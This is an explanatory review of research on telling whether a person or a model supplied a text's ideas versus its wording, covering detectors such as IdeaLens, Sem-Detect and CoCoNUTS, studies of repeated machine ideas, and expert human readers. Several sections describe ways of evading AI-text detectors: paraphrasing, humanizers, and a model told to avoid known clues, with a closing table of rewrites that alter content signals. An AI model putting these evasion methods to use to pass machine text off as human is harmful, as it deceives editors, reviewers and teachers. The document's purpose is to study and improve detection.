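In most of the experiments so far, the same person or model supplied both a text's ideas and its original wording. A detector can do well on such texts by recognizing either the ideas or the wording. To find out which it relies on, researchers need texts in which a person had the ideas and a model wrote the words, or the reverse.

In August 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* published an op-ed on government bonds by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller, and Pangram's detector rated it as entirely AI-generated. Druckenmiller replied, "Of course I used AI." Paul Gigot, who edits the paper's editorial pages, argued that what matters is whether an op-ed makes its author's own argument. Rajendhran and colleagues use the case to distinguish prose provenance (who wrote the words), which Pangram's detector assessed, from idea provenance (who decided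 what the text would say), which was Gigot's concern.

### Scoring a simplified version of the text

*Decoupling Content and Expression* (Bao, Rong and colleagues, 2025) introduces HART, a test set that includes mixed cases. The researchers collected human essays, paper introductions, stories and news articles, and had models reword them. They also had models write new texts from the same titles or prompts. They then disguised some of the machine texts by asking models to vary the phrasing or imitate a human sample, by using commercial humanizers, or by having people edit them.

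Their detection method needs no training on ideas. GPT-4o first rewrites each text in simple, concise language, and Fast-DetectGPT then measures how predictable the simplified version is. Since GPT-4o wrote all the simplified versions, differences in their scores should come mostly from how predictable the content is.

The main task was to say whether a machine had supplied the content, whoever had worded it. These are the results on the English texts:

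| Version that Fast-DetectGPT scored | AUROC | Caught at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 0.711 | 47% |
| Simplified text | 0.798 | 42% |
| Both, combined | 0.855 | 59% |

With the simplified text, the detector ranked documents better overall but caught fewer of them at the strict threshold. It also did worse than with the original text (0.738 against 0.862) at picking out texts whose content and wording were both machine-made. On another benchmark, with a different detector, simplifying lowered the scores for poetry and reviews. Bao and colleagues suggest that the meaning of such texts depends on how they are phrased. A concise version of a review may also leave out details such as the toilet door and the forgotten bread.

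HART has a weakness as a test of whether detectors recognize machine ideas, because models did most of the disguising. Most of the disguised texts are therefore still machine prose, and a detector that catches them may be responding to the wording rather than the ideas.

### Training an idea detector on labels for prose

Training a detector to identify who had the ideas would require many texts labelled with that information, and nobody has such labels at scale. Rajendhran and colleagues instead used labels for who wrote the words. They collected about a million English web documents that an earlier version of Pangram had labelled as entirely human or entirely AI. Each document had at least 500 words, and the collection covered eight formats, such as news articles, personal blogs and user reviews. The researchers assumed that in most of these documents, the same source had supplied both the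 ideas and the words.

They then removed the original wording by using Gemini models to turn each document into an outline, typically of 12 to 16 short descriptions, each tagged with a discourse role such as "evidence" or "rebuttal". Gemini then paraphrased the outline without seeing the document. They trained the detector, IdeaLens, to predict Pangram's label from the paraphrased outline. Although Pangram's labels are for prose, they can train a detector of ideas because the outline contains very little of the prose, so the detector has to rely on something else.

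Some of the labels must be wrong, because some people have a chatbot write up their own ideas. This does less harm than one might expect. Let $p$ be the probability that a machine had the ideas, given the outline. Suppose Pangram's label is "AI" for a share $a$ of documents with machine ideas and a smaller share $b$ of documents with human ideas. Then the probability of an "AI" label is:

$$b + (a-b)\,p$$

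The chance of an "AI" label rises with $p$, the chance that a machine had the ideas, so a detector that learns to predict the label also learns to rank documents by $p$. With $a = 0.95$ and $b = 0.10$, an outline with $p = 0.20$ has a 27% chance of an "AI" label, and one with $p = 0.90$ has an 86.5% chance.

The argument fails if the wrong labels are concentrated in one kind of content. If small-business owners often had chatbots write up their own advice, many documents with that advice would have an "AI" label, and the detector would learn to flag the owners' ideas.

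Rajendhran and colleagues also trained a twin model, ProseLens, from the same base model and on the same documents and labels. It differs only in reading the original text instead of the outline. If the two behave differently, the cause must be the input, not the labels, the choice of documents or the size of the model. The comparison can't show that the outlines contain only ideas in the intended sense, and they do contain other things, such as the topic.

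### Machine prose from human plans

Rajendhran and colleagues built a test set called IdeaShift to vary the human contribution step by step. They started with 237 human-written and 263 machine-written documents. For each document, a GPT-5.6 model wrote six new versions from prompts that revealed progressively more of the original.

One of the human documents was a restaurant review on a blog. The first prompt asked only for a dining and lifestyle post about a restaurant visit. Later prompts added the genre, audience and tone, then the themes (a cozy room overlooking a valley, a set menu that was good in parts), and the order of the discourse roles. The fifth prompt combined the themes with the full outline, and the last told the model to follow the outline exactly and add nothing.

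The table gives the percentage of the new versions that each detector flagged. In the last column, the original document, and therefore the plan, came from a machine:

| What the model was given | IdeaLens | ProseLens | Pangram 4 | IdeaLens, machine plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type and broad subject | 94.9 | 99.2 | 100.0 | 98.1 |
| Genre, audience and tone | 91.1 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 98.5 |
| Themes | 86.1 | 98.7 | 100.0 | 99.2 |
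| Themes and order of roles | 78.9 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 96.6 |
| Themes and full outline | 23.6 | 94.9 | 98.3 | 98.9 |
| Full outline, nothing added | 6.8 | 86.5 | 92.4 | 98.5 |

A model wrote all of this prose, so ProseLens and Pangram 4 correctly keep flagging it. IdeaLens's flag rate falls to 6.8% as the human plan becomes more detailed. The rate stays above 96% when the plan came from a machine, so a long prompt alone doesn't make IdeaLens classify a text as human.

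The large drop comes once the prompt includes the outline's content. By a loose measure of similarity, the versions written from themes already contained 83% of the items in the human originals, but IdeaLens still flagged most of these versions. This suggests that it relies more on details than on main points. A model given only the theme that the set menu was good in parts can generate a post that criticizes some dishes, but the choice of dishes will be made up.

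The final prompt is an easy test for IdeaLens because the model receives the kind of outline that IdeaLens reads and is not allowed to add to it. People usually give a chatbot rougher notes and let it fill the gaps. The fifth prompt is closer to that, but the model contributes some of the ideas, so neither "human" nor "machine" is a fully correct label.

IdeaLens was also much less likely than the prose detectors to flag human writing that a model had polished, paraphrased or rewritten. On ten outside benchmarks, it flagged 5.6% of these documents on average, compared with 46.0% for ProseLens and 52.0% for Pangram 4. When a model rewrote student essays while keeping their content, IdeaLens flagged 2.6% and Pangram 4 flagged 94.3%. IdeaLens did worse on a set of AI-edited texts from sources such as Wikipedia and Reddit, where it flagged 14%.

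When an editor has only one article to judge, the chance that an IdeaLens flag is correct depends on these error rates and on how common machine ideas are. IdeaLens catches 91.1% of fully machine-made documents on average. If half of the AI-worded op-eds that a newspaper received had machine ideas, about 94% of the flags would be correct, but if only one in ten did, about 64% would be. Rajendhran and colleagues ran IdeaLens on Druckenmiller's op-ed, and it gave a 98.3% probability of machine ideas, above its threshold of 86.3%. They caution that this is a prediction and not direct evidence of how he wrote it. Drafts or chat logs would be better evidence, and Gigot offered none.

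### Human prose from machine plans

For the reverse case, Rajendhran and colleagues needed prose that people had written from scratch. They had GPT-5.6 Sol write short stories from one-line genre prompts, then turned the stories into outlines. Seventeen computer science students and faculty members wrote 50 stories from the outlines, in person and without seeing the originals. The researchers named this collection TwiceTold.

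IdeaLens flagged 68% of these stories (95% confidence interval 54% to 79%), Pangram 4 flagged 8%, and ProseLens flagged none. Of the 50 machine originals, IdeaLens flagged 96% and the other two flagged all of them.

The writers kept about 94% of each outline, but about a fifth of the content of their stories was new. The stories also grew from about 500 words to 837 on average. The 16 stories that IdeaLens missed generally followed their outlines but added events or details about the story's world, and 12 of them had fantasy or speculative elements. Some of these misses may be partly correct, since a person supplied some of the ideas.

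Some of the evidence for machine ideas came from the names in the stories. GPT-5.6 Sol often called its characters Mara and its towns Bellweather, and the human writers took these names from the outlines. When the researchers replaced them with common American names and real cities, the average probability of machine ideas that IdeaLens reported fell from 79.8% to 69.4%. Most of the evidence therefore came from other features of the stories, but a fall of that size could take some stories below the threshold.

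The collection has only 50 stories, and the interval probably understates the uncertainty. It appears to have been calculated as if the stories were independent, but each writer contributed about three on average, and one person's stories may resemble each other. There is also no comparison group of stories that the same people wrote from outlines of human stories. IdeaLens flagged only 0.1% of the published human stories in StoryScope, so it probably doesn't flag human fiction in general. But a computer science student working through a list of plot points may write more mechanically than a published author, whether a person or a model made up the list.

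The result also depends on using outlines. When the researchers gave IdeaLens the full stories instead, it flagged only 6%. They suggest that the full text shows more of what the writers added. The human prose may also have affected the result, even though IdeaLens was trained only on outlines. A smaller version of IdeaLens, built on ModernBERT, flagged 28% of the stories from their outlines, while its twin flagged none, so the smaller pair shows the same contrast more weakly.

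### The same test in 24 languages

If IdeaLens detects ideas, it should work in languages it was not trained on, as long as the outline can be written in English. Rajendhran and colleagues tested this with 10,160 human-written web pages from before 2022 in 24 languages. For each page, Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote two new versions in the same language, one from the document type and broad subject and the other from the page's full outline.

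IdeaLens flagged 0.1% of the human pages, 95.3% of the machine-written versions with machine ideas and 0.7% of the machine-written versions with human ideas. Pangram 4 flagged 85.4% of the versions with machine ideas and 61.9% of those with human ideas, but its results varied greatly between languages. It caught every German text with machine ideas but none of the Amharic ones, while IdeaLens caught 96.0% of the Amharic ones.

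When the researchers had a sample of the texts translated into English, IdeaLens's classifications hardly changed, but the share of machine-written texts with human ideas that Pangram 4 flagged rose from 51.3% to 97.0%. Translation kept the ideas but put them into English machine prose, which Pangram 4 detects much better than machine prose in Tamil or Amharic.

Gemini wrote all of the machine texts in this test and also prepares IdeaLens's outlines. The result shows that one model's ideas look much the same in 24 languages, but not how well IdeaLens would do on texts by other models in those languages.

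### What IdeaLens treats as a machine idea

To find out what IdeaLens responds to, Rajendhran and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the outline items that IdeaLens scored as most human and most machine-like, and asked it to propose features that distinguish the two groups. After merging duplicates, they had 79 features, which they grouped into four contrasts.

The first distinction is between details that matter, like the camera reviewer's note about the blocked hatch, and details that would fit anything, like the speaker's "premium audio fidelity". Advice that could apply to any problem also belongs in the second group.

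Machine ideas can also look specific without being usable. One machine item lists risk reduction strategies, Agile methodologies and strict testing as ways for software teams to handle technical obstacles, but doesn't explain how to do any of them. A human item gives a shop's earnings from selling athletic gear as 700 yuan in ten days, more than twice the highest expected cost of some prizes, so a reader can check whether the shop could afford them.

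A third difference is whether the claims go beyond the evidence. One machine-written item predicts that the 2025 Kia K4 will leave "a permanent legacy" as the standard for its class. One human-written item says only that a new fleet of trains should enter service in mid-2022, starting from a maintenance centre in Montreal.

Finally, machine-generated ideas tend to leave out drawbacks. One machine-generated review praises the "ideal equilibrium" of a MacBook Air and mentions no drawbacks. A human blogger, by contrast, plans to stop at the first level of a dog-training certificate because the nearest training site is 250 miles away.

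Similarly, the machine-written review of Trattoria Lucia says the restaurant "is sure to impress", and the paraphrase says it "won't let you down", which is the same unsupported claim in plainer words. The visitor says the pasta was good but the portion was tiny for 19 euros, and tells readers which table to avoid.

The researchers tested the features on 13,616 items from other documents. Of the 79 features, 64 leaned in the expected direction, one leaned the other way and 14 were unclear. Most of the associations were moderate. For example, 67% of the time, an item that cites a source readers could look up gets a more human score than an item that doesn't. If there were no association, the figure would be 50%.

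The tests compare the features with IdeaLens's scores, not with the true origin of the ideas, so they describe human and machine writing only to the extent that those scores are accurate. The features are also a poor way to judge a single sentence, because two models that rated the same items agreed well on whether each feature points to human or machine ideas, but only moderately on which items have it.

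### Whether the structure of an argument matters

Rajendhran and colleagues conclude that IdeaLens relies mainly on the content of the outlines, not their structure. Its AUROC on held-out web documents was 0.995 with full outlines, and fell only to 0.993 when either the role labels were removed or the items were put in random order. With the roles alone, such as "claim, evidence, rebuttal", it was 0.601, not far above guessing.

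These figures weaken the idea that the shape of an argument reveals its origin, but less than they seem to, because IdeaLens was trained on outlines with content and then tested on outlines without any. When the researchers trained a ModernBERT classifier on roles alone, its AUROC was 0.913. It detected 39.0% of machine documents at a false positive rate of 1.5%, while the version trained on full outlines detected 86.9% at 2.0%.

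Structure therefore carries evidence of origin, as StoryScope found for plots, but it adds little for a detector that already has the content. The order of the parts may not be the main source of that evidence, because a list of roles also shows which roles a document uses and how many items it has. In IdeaShift, telling the model the order of the human author's roles lowered IdeaLens's flag rate by only seven points.

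### A paraphrase that the prose detectors handled better

When DIPPER paraphrased student essays written by a model, the idea detector IdeaLens caught 77.6% of them, while the prose detector ProseLens caught 97.1% and Pangram 4 caught 95.1%. This is the opposite of what we would expect if paraphrasing hides style and leaves content in place.

The prose detectors probably did well because they detected DIPPER's own machine style. IdeaLens cannot use that style because its input does not include the prose.

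IdeaLens's losses are harder to explain. Rajendhran and colleagues suspect that DIPPER changed the content of the essays, but they measured such changes only for other paraphrasers, on another benchmark. With one kind of paraphraser, the documents that IdeaLens still detected had kept 84% of their outline items on average, while those it newly missed had kept 34%. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove that it applies to the essays. DIPPER's heaviest paraphrases scored well for preserved meaning in the 2023 tests. If Rajendhran and colleagues are right, either DIPPER changed the essays more than it changed the texts in those tests, or a high score for overall meaning can hide the loss of details that IdeaLens needs.

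The DIPPER result is an extreme case, but IdeaLens has no general advantage in catching disguised machine text. Across seven benchmarks with humanized or otherwise attacked texts, its detection rate fell 6.4 points, from 89.6% to 83.2%. Pangram 4's fell 4.9 points to 94.7%, and ProseLens's fell 10.6 points to 89.3%. Pangram 4 is the better choice for someone who only wants to know whether a model wrote the words. IdeaLens is more useful when a person has rewritten a model's ideas or a model has written up a person's.

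### Labels, topics and leaks

IdeaLens was trained on Pangram's labels, so errors in those labels could have caused errors in IdeaLens. But the two mostly gave different results on the mixed texts, so IdeaLens did not simply learn to imitate Pangram. It also flagged only about one in 10,000 web pages from 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Rajendhran and colleagues did not measure how many of its remaining errors come from wrong labels.

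IdeaLens could also be relying on topic, since the researchers don't report matching topics in the training data. But in IdeaShift, it flagged 3.4% of the human originals and 94.9% of the machine versions with the same broad subject, and a detector that used only the subject would have given each pair similar scores. The match is loose, since two restaurant posts can be about different restaurants. The StoryScope prompts are more specific, and IdeaLens flagged 97.0% of the machine stories there. Topic can't explain most of its success, but it could still lead to false accusations against people who write about subjects that are common in machine text.

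Wording could also affect the outlines if Gemini recognizes machine prose, the same risk as with its answers about plot in StoryScope. The mixed texts are again the best evidence against this, because if the effect were strong enough, IdeaLens would have flagged machine prose written from full human plans and passed the human-written stories, as ProseLens did. IdeaLens also gave the same verdict on 98.6% of documents after a model paraphrased them sentence by sentence, and on 98.8% when GPT-5.6 extracted the outlines instead of Gemini.

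However, outlines vary by chance. When the researchers extracted five outlines from each document, all five led to the same verdict for 94% of a random sample from outside benchmarks, but for only 52.5% of documents close to the threshold. A borderline verdict may therefore depend on which outline Gemini happens to produce.

The most serious open problem is that IdeaLens misses many stories by newer models. It caught 97.0% of stories by StoryScope's five models, but only 78.5% of stories by GPT-5.6 Sol, 62.8% by GPT-6 Astra, 51.2% by Claude Fable 5.1 and 51.0% by Claude Opus 5. Pangram 4 caught at least 99% of the stories by each model. The ideas in the newer models' stories may be more like people's, or just different from those IdeaLens was trained to recognize. ProseLens caught only 17.2% of the Fable 5.1 stories, so outdated training data is probably part of the reason. Retraining IdeaLens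 on newer models' stories would show how much of the loss is permanent.

### Comparing the claims in peer reviews

Peer review is one area where separating ideas from words has a practical use. The machine learning conference ICML banned all use of language models by reviewers in 2025, but in 2026 it allowed them for editing and clarity. To enforce a rule like the 2026 one, organizers have to distinguish a review that a person wrote and a model edited from one that a model generated.

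IdeaLens is relatively weak here, detecting between 65% and 74% of the reviews in three machine-written sets. This may be because any review has to discuss the details of a particular paper and list its weaknesses, so vague details and unmentioned drawbacks are less revealing than they are in a blog post.

Duarte, Tufts and colleagues (2026), in *Sem-Detect*, use the fact that several machine reviews of the same paper tend to make the same points. Their detector splits a review into claims and compares them with the claims in three machine reviews of the same paper that gave it the same score. For each claim $c_i$, it finds the most similar claim in the set $R$ of machine claims, and it averages the results:

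$$\text{similarity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{r \in R}\cos(c_i, r)$$

The cosine measures how close two claims are in meaning. If a review makes three claims and their closest matches score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the review's similarity is 0.7.

The researchers tested this on reviews from two large machine learning conferences in 2021 and 2022. Four models wrote new reviews of the same papers and polished the human ones. The median similarity was about 0.73 for machine reviews and 0.64 for both human reviews and polished human reviews. Polishing put the human claims into the words of the same models that wrote the machine reviews, but didn't bring them noticeably closer to machine claims. So the measure mostly reflects what the reviewers said.

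The full detector relies less on ideas alone, because four of its nine features measure how predictable the text is. It correctly labelled 91.2% of machine reviews and 91.6% of polished ones, and it mislabelled fewer than 3.5% of polished reviews as machine reviews. But it also labelled 35.4% of untouched human reviews as polished, so it is much better at identifying who had the ideas than at detecting whether a model edited the prose. It caught only 67% of machine reviews by models it hadn't been trained on, down from 91%.

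A detector can get results like these without comparing claims. When Duarte and colleagues grouped model-polished reviews with human ones, their detector's AUROC was 0.990, while Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars did little better than guessing. But RADAR, which reads only the review and was trained against a paraphraser, scored 0.966. It may be detecting content, or it may have learned how a model's own prose differs from prose a model has polished.

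The same uncertainty affects *CoCoNUTS* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which presents about 316,000 reviews labelled by who supplied the content. A human review still counts as human after a model polishes it or translates it into Chinese and back, and a machine review still counts as machine-made after a second model paraphrases it. Reviews to which a model added new criticisms form a third class.

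Chen and colleagues train their detector to predict several things at once, including who supplied the content and which model family shaped the final style. If Qwen3 wrote a review and Gemini polished it, the correct labels are Qwen3 for content and Gemini's family for style. They intend this to teach the detector to separate content from style, and it reached a macro-F1 above 98% on the three classes. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 59% when prompted to judge by content, with one example of each class.

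However, the detector reads the full text, so it could learn to recognize Qwen3's phrasing after Gemini has polished it. That would be a surface signal, even though the label refers to content. The test reviews also came from the same collection as the training reviews, so the score is weak evidence of how well the detector would work on other models and prompts.

Estimates of how many reviews are fully machine-made can depend on the detector. Duarte and colleagues compared their detector, Sem-Detect, with EditLens, a Pangram detector that estimates how much AI has edited a text, on reviews of about 600 papers submitted to the 2026 ICLR conference. EditLens classed 24% of the reviews as fully machine-made, and Sem-Detect classed 5%. The true figure is unknown, but 5% is probably too low because Sem-Detect misses about a third of the reviews by unfamiliar models, and the 24% may include human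 reviews that a model rewrote heavily.

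## Repeated topics, repeated structures and what expert readers notice

It is usually unclear why a classifier labels a text as it does, but comparing texts directly can show what models repeat. In Franz Kafka's very short story "Give It Up", a man hurrying to the station in an unfamiliar town asks a policeman the way. The policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the first part of the story and had it write 100 endings.

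None of the endings resembled Kafka's. In 50 of them the policeman tells the man to take the second left, in 18 he says the second right, and 16 mention a bakery as a landmark. The sentences differ. In one the man has to cross a square, and in another he has to pass an old library. A paraphraser would change the sentences but keep the directions, so this repetition is a content signal.

### Counting repeated plot turns

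Xu and colleagues call these repetitions echoes. To measure echoes, they took prompts from 50 stories on a Reddit writing forum and 50 plot summaries of television episodes, and compared the human originals with versions by GPT-4 and Llama 3. They cut each story into segments of 30 or 50 words. At each cut, a model wrote 20 new continuations of the story so far, and GPT-4 judged whether each contained a plot turn like the one in a given later segment.

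A segment's score is based on the negative logarithm of the share of continuations that echo it, so rarer plot turns score higher. An echo in 10 of 20 continuations gives 0.7, and an echo in 1 of 20 gives 3.0. The score also gives more weight to echoes that appear when the model was given only a little of the story, because it then had less to guide it towards that plot turn.

Human stories scored much higher than machine stories, by more than 6 points in the case of Llama 3. When GPT-4 wrote the continuations for Llama 3's stories, the stories' scores rose by only 0.6 points on the television plots and 1.6 on the Reddit prompts, so the two models mostly use the same plot turns.

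All the continuations came from models, though. The scores show that models rarely come up with the plots people write, which is useful for detection, but they don't show that people repeat each other less than models do. Testing that would require many people to continue the same story.

Xu and colleagues also had Llama 3 paraphrase ten of the human stories. The plot score fell by 4% on average, while perplexity, which measures how unpredictable the tokens are, fell by 15%. The plots therefore stayed nearly as unusual after the model reworded them. The test was small, and the researchers didn't repeat it with machine stories.

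### How much of the similarity comes from the prompt

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) looked for repetition in many more models. They took 100 open-ended prompts from real chatbot requests, collected 50 answers per prompt from each of 25 models, and measured how similar the answers' embeddings were. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. The average between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

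These figures look less striking next to a suitable baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared them with answers to unrelated prompts, which had similarities of only 0.1 to 0.2. But two answers to the same prompt share a subject and usually a length and tone, so they are fairly close even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured this with the original answers. Pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them were above 0.8, compared with 61% of all same-prompt pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. Some repetition of ideas remains after this correction, but much of the similarity comes from answering the same question.

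Reading the answers for their ideas gives a clearer result. When one prompt asked for a metaphor about time, Jiang and colleagues saw two main groups of answers, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label what each answer compared time to, and the labels showed one dominant idea with many rare alternatives. Among 750 answers from 15 newer models, 80.5% used a river and 13.6% a weaver. Among 2,150 answers from the original study's models, the figures were 90.2% and 3.3%.

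Time was also among the least varied of the 12 subjects that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. Across the 12 subjects, the most common idea made up 48% of the answers that the labelling model could classify. The most effective rewordings of the prompt reduced that to about 35%.

Neither study includes human answers for comparison. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and if 80% of people did so when asked, the metaphor would not help detect machine-written text. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers from crowdworkers in a small pilot, but they suspected most of the answers came from language models.

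### Why one text can look ordinary

The phrase "take the second left" appears in about half of GPT-4's endings to Kafka's story, but someone who reads only one ending has no reason to be suspicious of it, since a policeman might well say that. Xu and colleagues suggest that this explains why studies disagree about whether models are creative. A story that seems original on its own may seem banal to a reader who has seen many others by the same model.

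A collection also makes it possible to find a habit without knowing what to look for, because the texts can be compared with each other. If two of GPT-4's endings are picked at random, the chance that both say "second left" or both say "second right" is:

$$0.50^2 + 0.18^2 \approx 0.28$$

Ten endings form 45 pairs, so we would expect about 13 pairs to match on the direction. If human endings matched in only one pair in a hundred, ten of them would usually contain no match at all. (The one in a hundred is an assumption, since nobody collected human endings.)

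But texts may also match because students copied from each other or used the same textbook. Even if a chatbot wrote most of the texts in a class, a student who happened to write "second left" on her own would match them. A repeated idea is therefore better evidence about the collection than about any one text in it.

A reader who knows a model's habits can apply that knowledge to a single text. In a study of expert readers, described below, 63% of the articles written by GPT-4o and 70% of those written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet included someone called Emily or Sarah. Either name is unremarkable in one article, but a detector or an editor who has seen hundreds of machine-written articles could treat an expert called Sarah as weak evidence that a machine wrote the text. A paraphraser would normally keep her name.

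### Stories that answer the same questions

Texts can also repeat a structure even when they share no events or names. The machine-written review of Trattoria Lucia covers the location, the food, the staff and the room, the menu, and who would enjoy the restaurant. A model could review a hotel in Lisbon by covering the same topics in the same order. The two reviews would seem alike despite having few facts in common.

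*QUDSIM* (Namuduri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measures this kind of similarity using a theory from linguistics in which each passage of a text answers an implicit question, called a question under discussion. GPT-4o divides a text into segments, removes names and other particulars, and writes one or two questions that each segment answers. It then looks for sentences in a second text that answer the same questions.

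Take segment $i$ of text $S$ and segment $j$ of text $T$. Let $Q_i$ be the questions from segment $S_i$, and $A_q$ the sentences in $T$ that answer question $q$. The similarity from $S_i$ to $T_j$ is the average share of those answers found in $T_j$:

$$\text{sim}(S_i \to T_j) = \frac{1}{|Q_i|}\sum_{q \in Q_i}\frac{|A_q \cap T_j|}{|A_q|}$$

Suppose $S_i$ has two questions. Four sentences in $T$ answer the first, and three of them are in $T_j$. Two sentences answer the second, and one of them is in $T_j$. The similarity is the average of 0.75 and 0.5, or 0.625. The program then repeats the calculation in the other direction, from $T_j$ to $S_i$, and counts the segments as a match only if both figures are high enough. This prevents a match when one text covers at length a question that the other answers briefly. If several consecutive segments match, the two texts share a template.

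One prompt is for a story in which the head of NASA has to tell the incoming President why it is a secret that the Earth is flat. In a variant, the secret is that the Earth is the centre of the solar system. Gemini's stories for the two prompts have nearly the same outline, in which an official briefs a leader on a secret, explains how and why the government has deceived the public, and reflects on the burden of preventing social upheaval. GPT-4o's story for the first prompt follows this outline too. A person who answered the first prompt wrote a series of memories instead, so the prompt doesn't require a briefing.

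Namuduri and colleagues compared 100 obituaries, stories and blog posts, 90 of them written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The models reused structures across different subjects more than people did. Even obituaries of different people written by different models were more alike than those written by humans.

Only ten of the documents were written by humans, and some of those were stories, so the finding about obituaries is based on a few articles from the *New York Times*. A newspaper's obituaries probably follow a house format, which should make them more alike and makes the finding more impressive. But the human texts averaged 1,216 words and the machine texts 455. A longer text may spread its answers over more segments, which would lower its similarity scores.

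The results for templates are also mixed. On average, a pair of texts by Claude and GPT-4o had 1.2 places where two consecutive segments matched. Pairs by Claude and Gemini had 0.8, slightly fewer than the 0.9 for Claude and human writers. Runs of three matching segments distinguished pairs of models from pairs of a model and a person more clearly. Any two models averaged about 0.27 runs per pair, and a model and a person averaged between 0 and 0.1, but these averages come from very few runs.

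The measure is rough. The program's matches had an F1 of only 0.38 against matches that linguistics students made by hand. That was better than comparing embeddings (0.29), but hardly better than asking GPT-4o mini to rate the similarity directly (0.36). The students also often disagreed with each other. The segments that two of them chose as answers to a question overlapped by 56% on average.

A faithful paraphrase that keeps a text in order answers the same questions in the same order, so it should preserve any template the text shares with others. A reader who knows the template could then recognize it in a single paraphrased text.

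### What experts said about stories in 2023

In an early study of expert readers, *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023), ten people with expertise in creative writing judged the quality of 48 short stories rather than their origin. Professionals had written 12 of the stories, and ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 had each written 12 more from the same plots. Three experts judged each story using 14 yes-or-no tests, which other writers had helped design, covering areas such as originality and depth of detail.

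The professionals' stories passed 84.7% of the tests on average. Stories by ChatGPT passed 9%, and those by Claude, the best of the three models, passed 30%. The experts agreed only moderately on individual tests but more strongly on how many tests a story passed.

These models are now several generations old. A low score also isn't by itself a sign of machine origin, since an amateur's story might fail many of the same tests. But the study shows that expert readers can see large differences between stories with the same plot. Some of those differences may lie in the prose and some in how the writer developed the plot, and the overall pass rates don't separate the two.

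### How well frequent users detect machine articles

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) showed readers 300 non-fiction articles and asked whether a human or a model wrote each one. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and models wrote the other half, each from the title and subtitle of one of the human articles. The readers worked through five batches of 60 and were not told which answers were right.

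Experience with chatbots made a large difference. On ordinary GPT-4o articles, four people who rarely or never wrote with chatbots caught 57% of the machine articles and wrongly flagged about half of the human ones. Five people who often did caught 93% and wrongly flagged about 4%. The researchers had selected four of these five for doing well on a similar test, so the result doesn't show that every frequent user can do as well.

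The majority vote of the five experts was wrong on one of the 300 articles, a machine-written article that it classified as human. It classified none of the 150 human articles as machine-written, which is consistent with an underlying false positive rate of up to about 2%.

In one batch, GPT-4o paraphrased its own articles sentence by sentence. The experts still caught all 30 by vote, and individual experts caught between 87% and 100%. In another batch, o1-pro wrote the articles with a guide to the clues the experts used, and was told to avoid them. The experts again caught all 30 by vote, although one of the five caught none. Fast-DetectGPT caught 57% of the paraphrased articles and 23% of the o1-pro articles.

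The experts still had plenty of surface signals in the paraphrased articles, because GPT-4o had replaced its own wording with more of its own. They mentioned typical AI vocabulary in 88% of their explanations for these articles, compared with 70% for GPT-4o's unparaphrased ones. Their success with paraphrased text therefore doesn't show that they rely on content. The humanized articles aren't a clean test of content either, because the instructions asked for specific people, places and figures as well as a different style.

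### Which clues were about content

The experts explained each decision in a paragraph, and GPT-4o sorted the explanations into categories. These were among the most common. The last column is an approximate classification that Russell and colleagues didn't make themselves:

| Clue | Share of explanations | What experts noticed in machine text | Kind of sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 53.1% | Overused words such as "crucial" and "vibrant" | Wording |
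| Sentence structure | 35.9% | "Not only … but also", lists of three | Wording |
| Grammar and punctuation | 24.8% | Few mistakes, little variety | Wording |
| Originality | 23.7% | Safe choices, no surprises or humour | Both |
| Quotes | 22.3% | Formal, and much like the surrounding text | Both |
| Clarity | 19.5% | Too much explanation, irrelevant details | Both |

The three most common clues are about wording. The other three are partly about content, because a faithful paraphrase could make a quotation sound more natural but couldn't add a surprise or remove an irrelevant detail. The experts also noticed cheerful conclusions that summed up the article, and these remained after paraphrasing.

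Experts can miss even a common content signal. Only one of the five noticed how often people named Emily or Sarah appeared. An editor with a single article may be less likely to notice than that expert was, because the names recur within a batch of 60. The paraphrase test lacked this clue because the researchers gave GPT-4o names from the human articles.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

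People can't always tell what led them to a judgement. An expert might recognize a machine article from its general tone, then mention "crucial" because a single word is easy to point to. Counting how often experts mention a clue therefore doesn't measure how much they rely on it.

The experts' mistakes suggest that they did rely on some of the wording clues they gave as reasons. The expert who caught none of the humanized articles had treated contractions and slang as signs of a human writer. This expert caught 93% of the paraphrased GPT-4o articles but only 17% of o1-pro's ordinary articles, which often used contractions and colloquial phrases. Another expert relied heavily on AI vocabulary and did worst on articles by Claude, which this expert had never used and whose characteristic words differ from ChatGPT's.

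There is no similar evidence for the content clues. An expert who calls an article unoriginal may be reacting to its phrasing. A better test would show experts texts that people wrote from a model's plans, like the 50 stories in TwiceTold. If experts still recognized the machine's ideas in human prose, originality would probably be a real reason for their judgements.

The study's design also removed one content signal, the choice of subject. Every machine article had the title and subtitle of a human one, so a person had already chosen the topic and often the angle. This makes the comparison fairer. But someone who asks a chatbot for "an interesting science article" lets the model choose the subject, and if models keep returning to the same few subjects, people who read many such articles would have a clue that this study couldn't measure.

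## Which rewrites reach the content

A paraphraser normally keeps the subject that the first writer chose and most of what the text says about it. Other rewrites change more. This table orders them by how much they do to the content, though a real rewrite often combines several:

| Rewrite | Signs in the content that it can change | Main cost | Still a paraphrase? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Few, and mostly by accident | Small errors of fact | Yes |
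| Reordering | The order of events, a template shared with other texts | Broken links between the parts | Usually |
| Deleting | Things the text contains, such as an explained theme | Lost information | Not once whole points are missing |
| Adding or replacing | Things the text lacks, such as details a reader could check | Invention, or the work of finding out | No |
| Starting again from human material | Nearly all, because a person now supplies the content | Someone must have the material | Yes, but of the human text |

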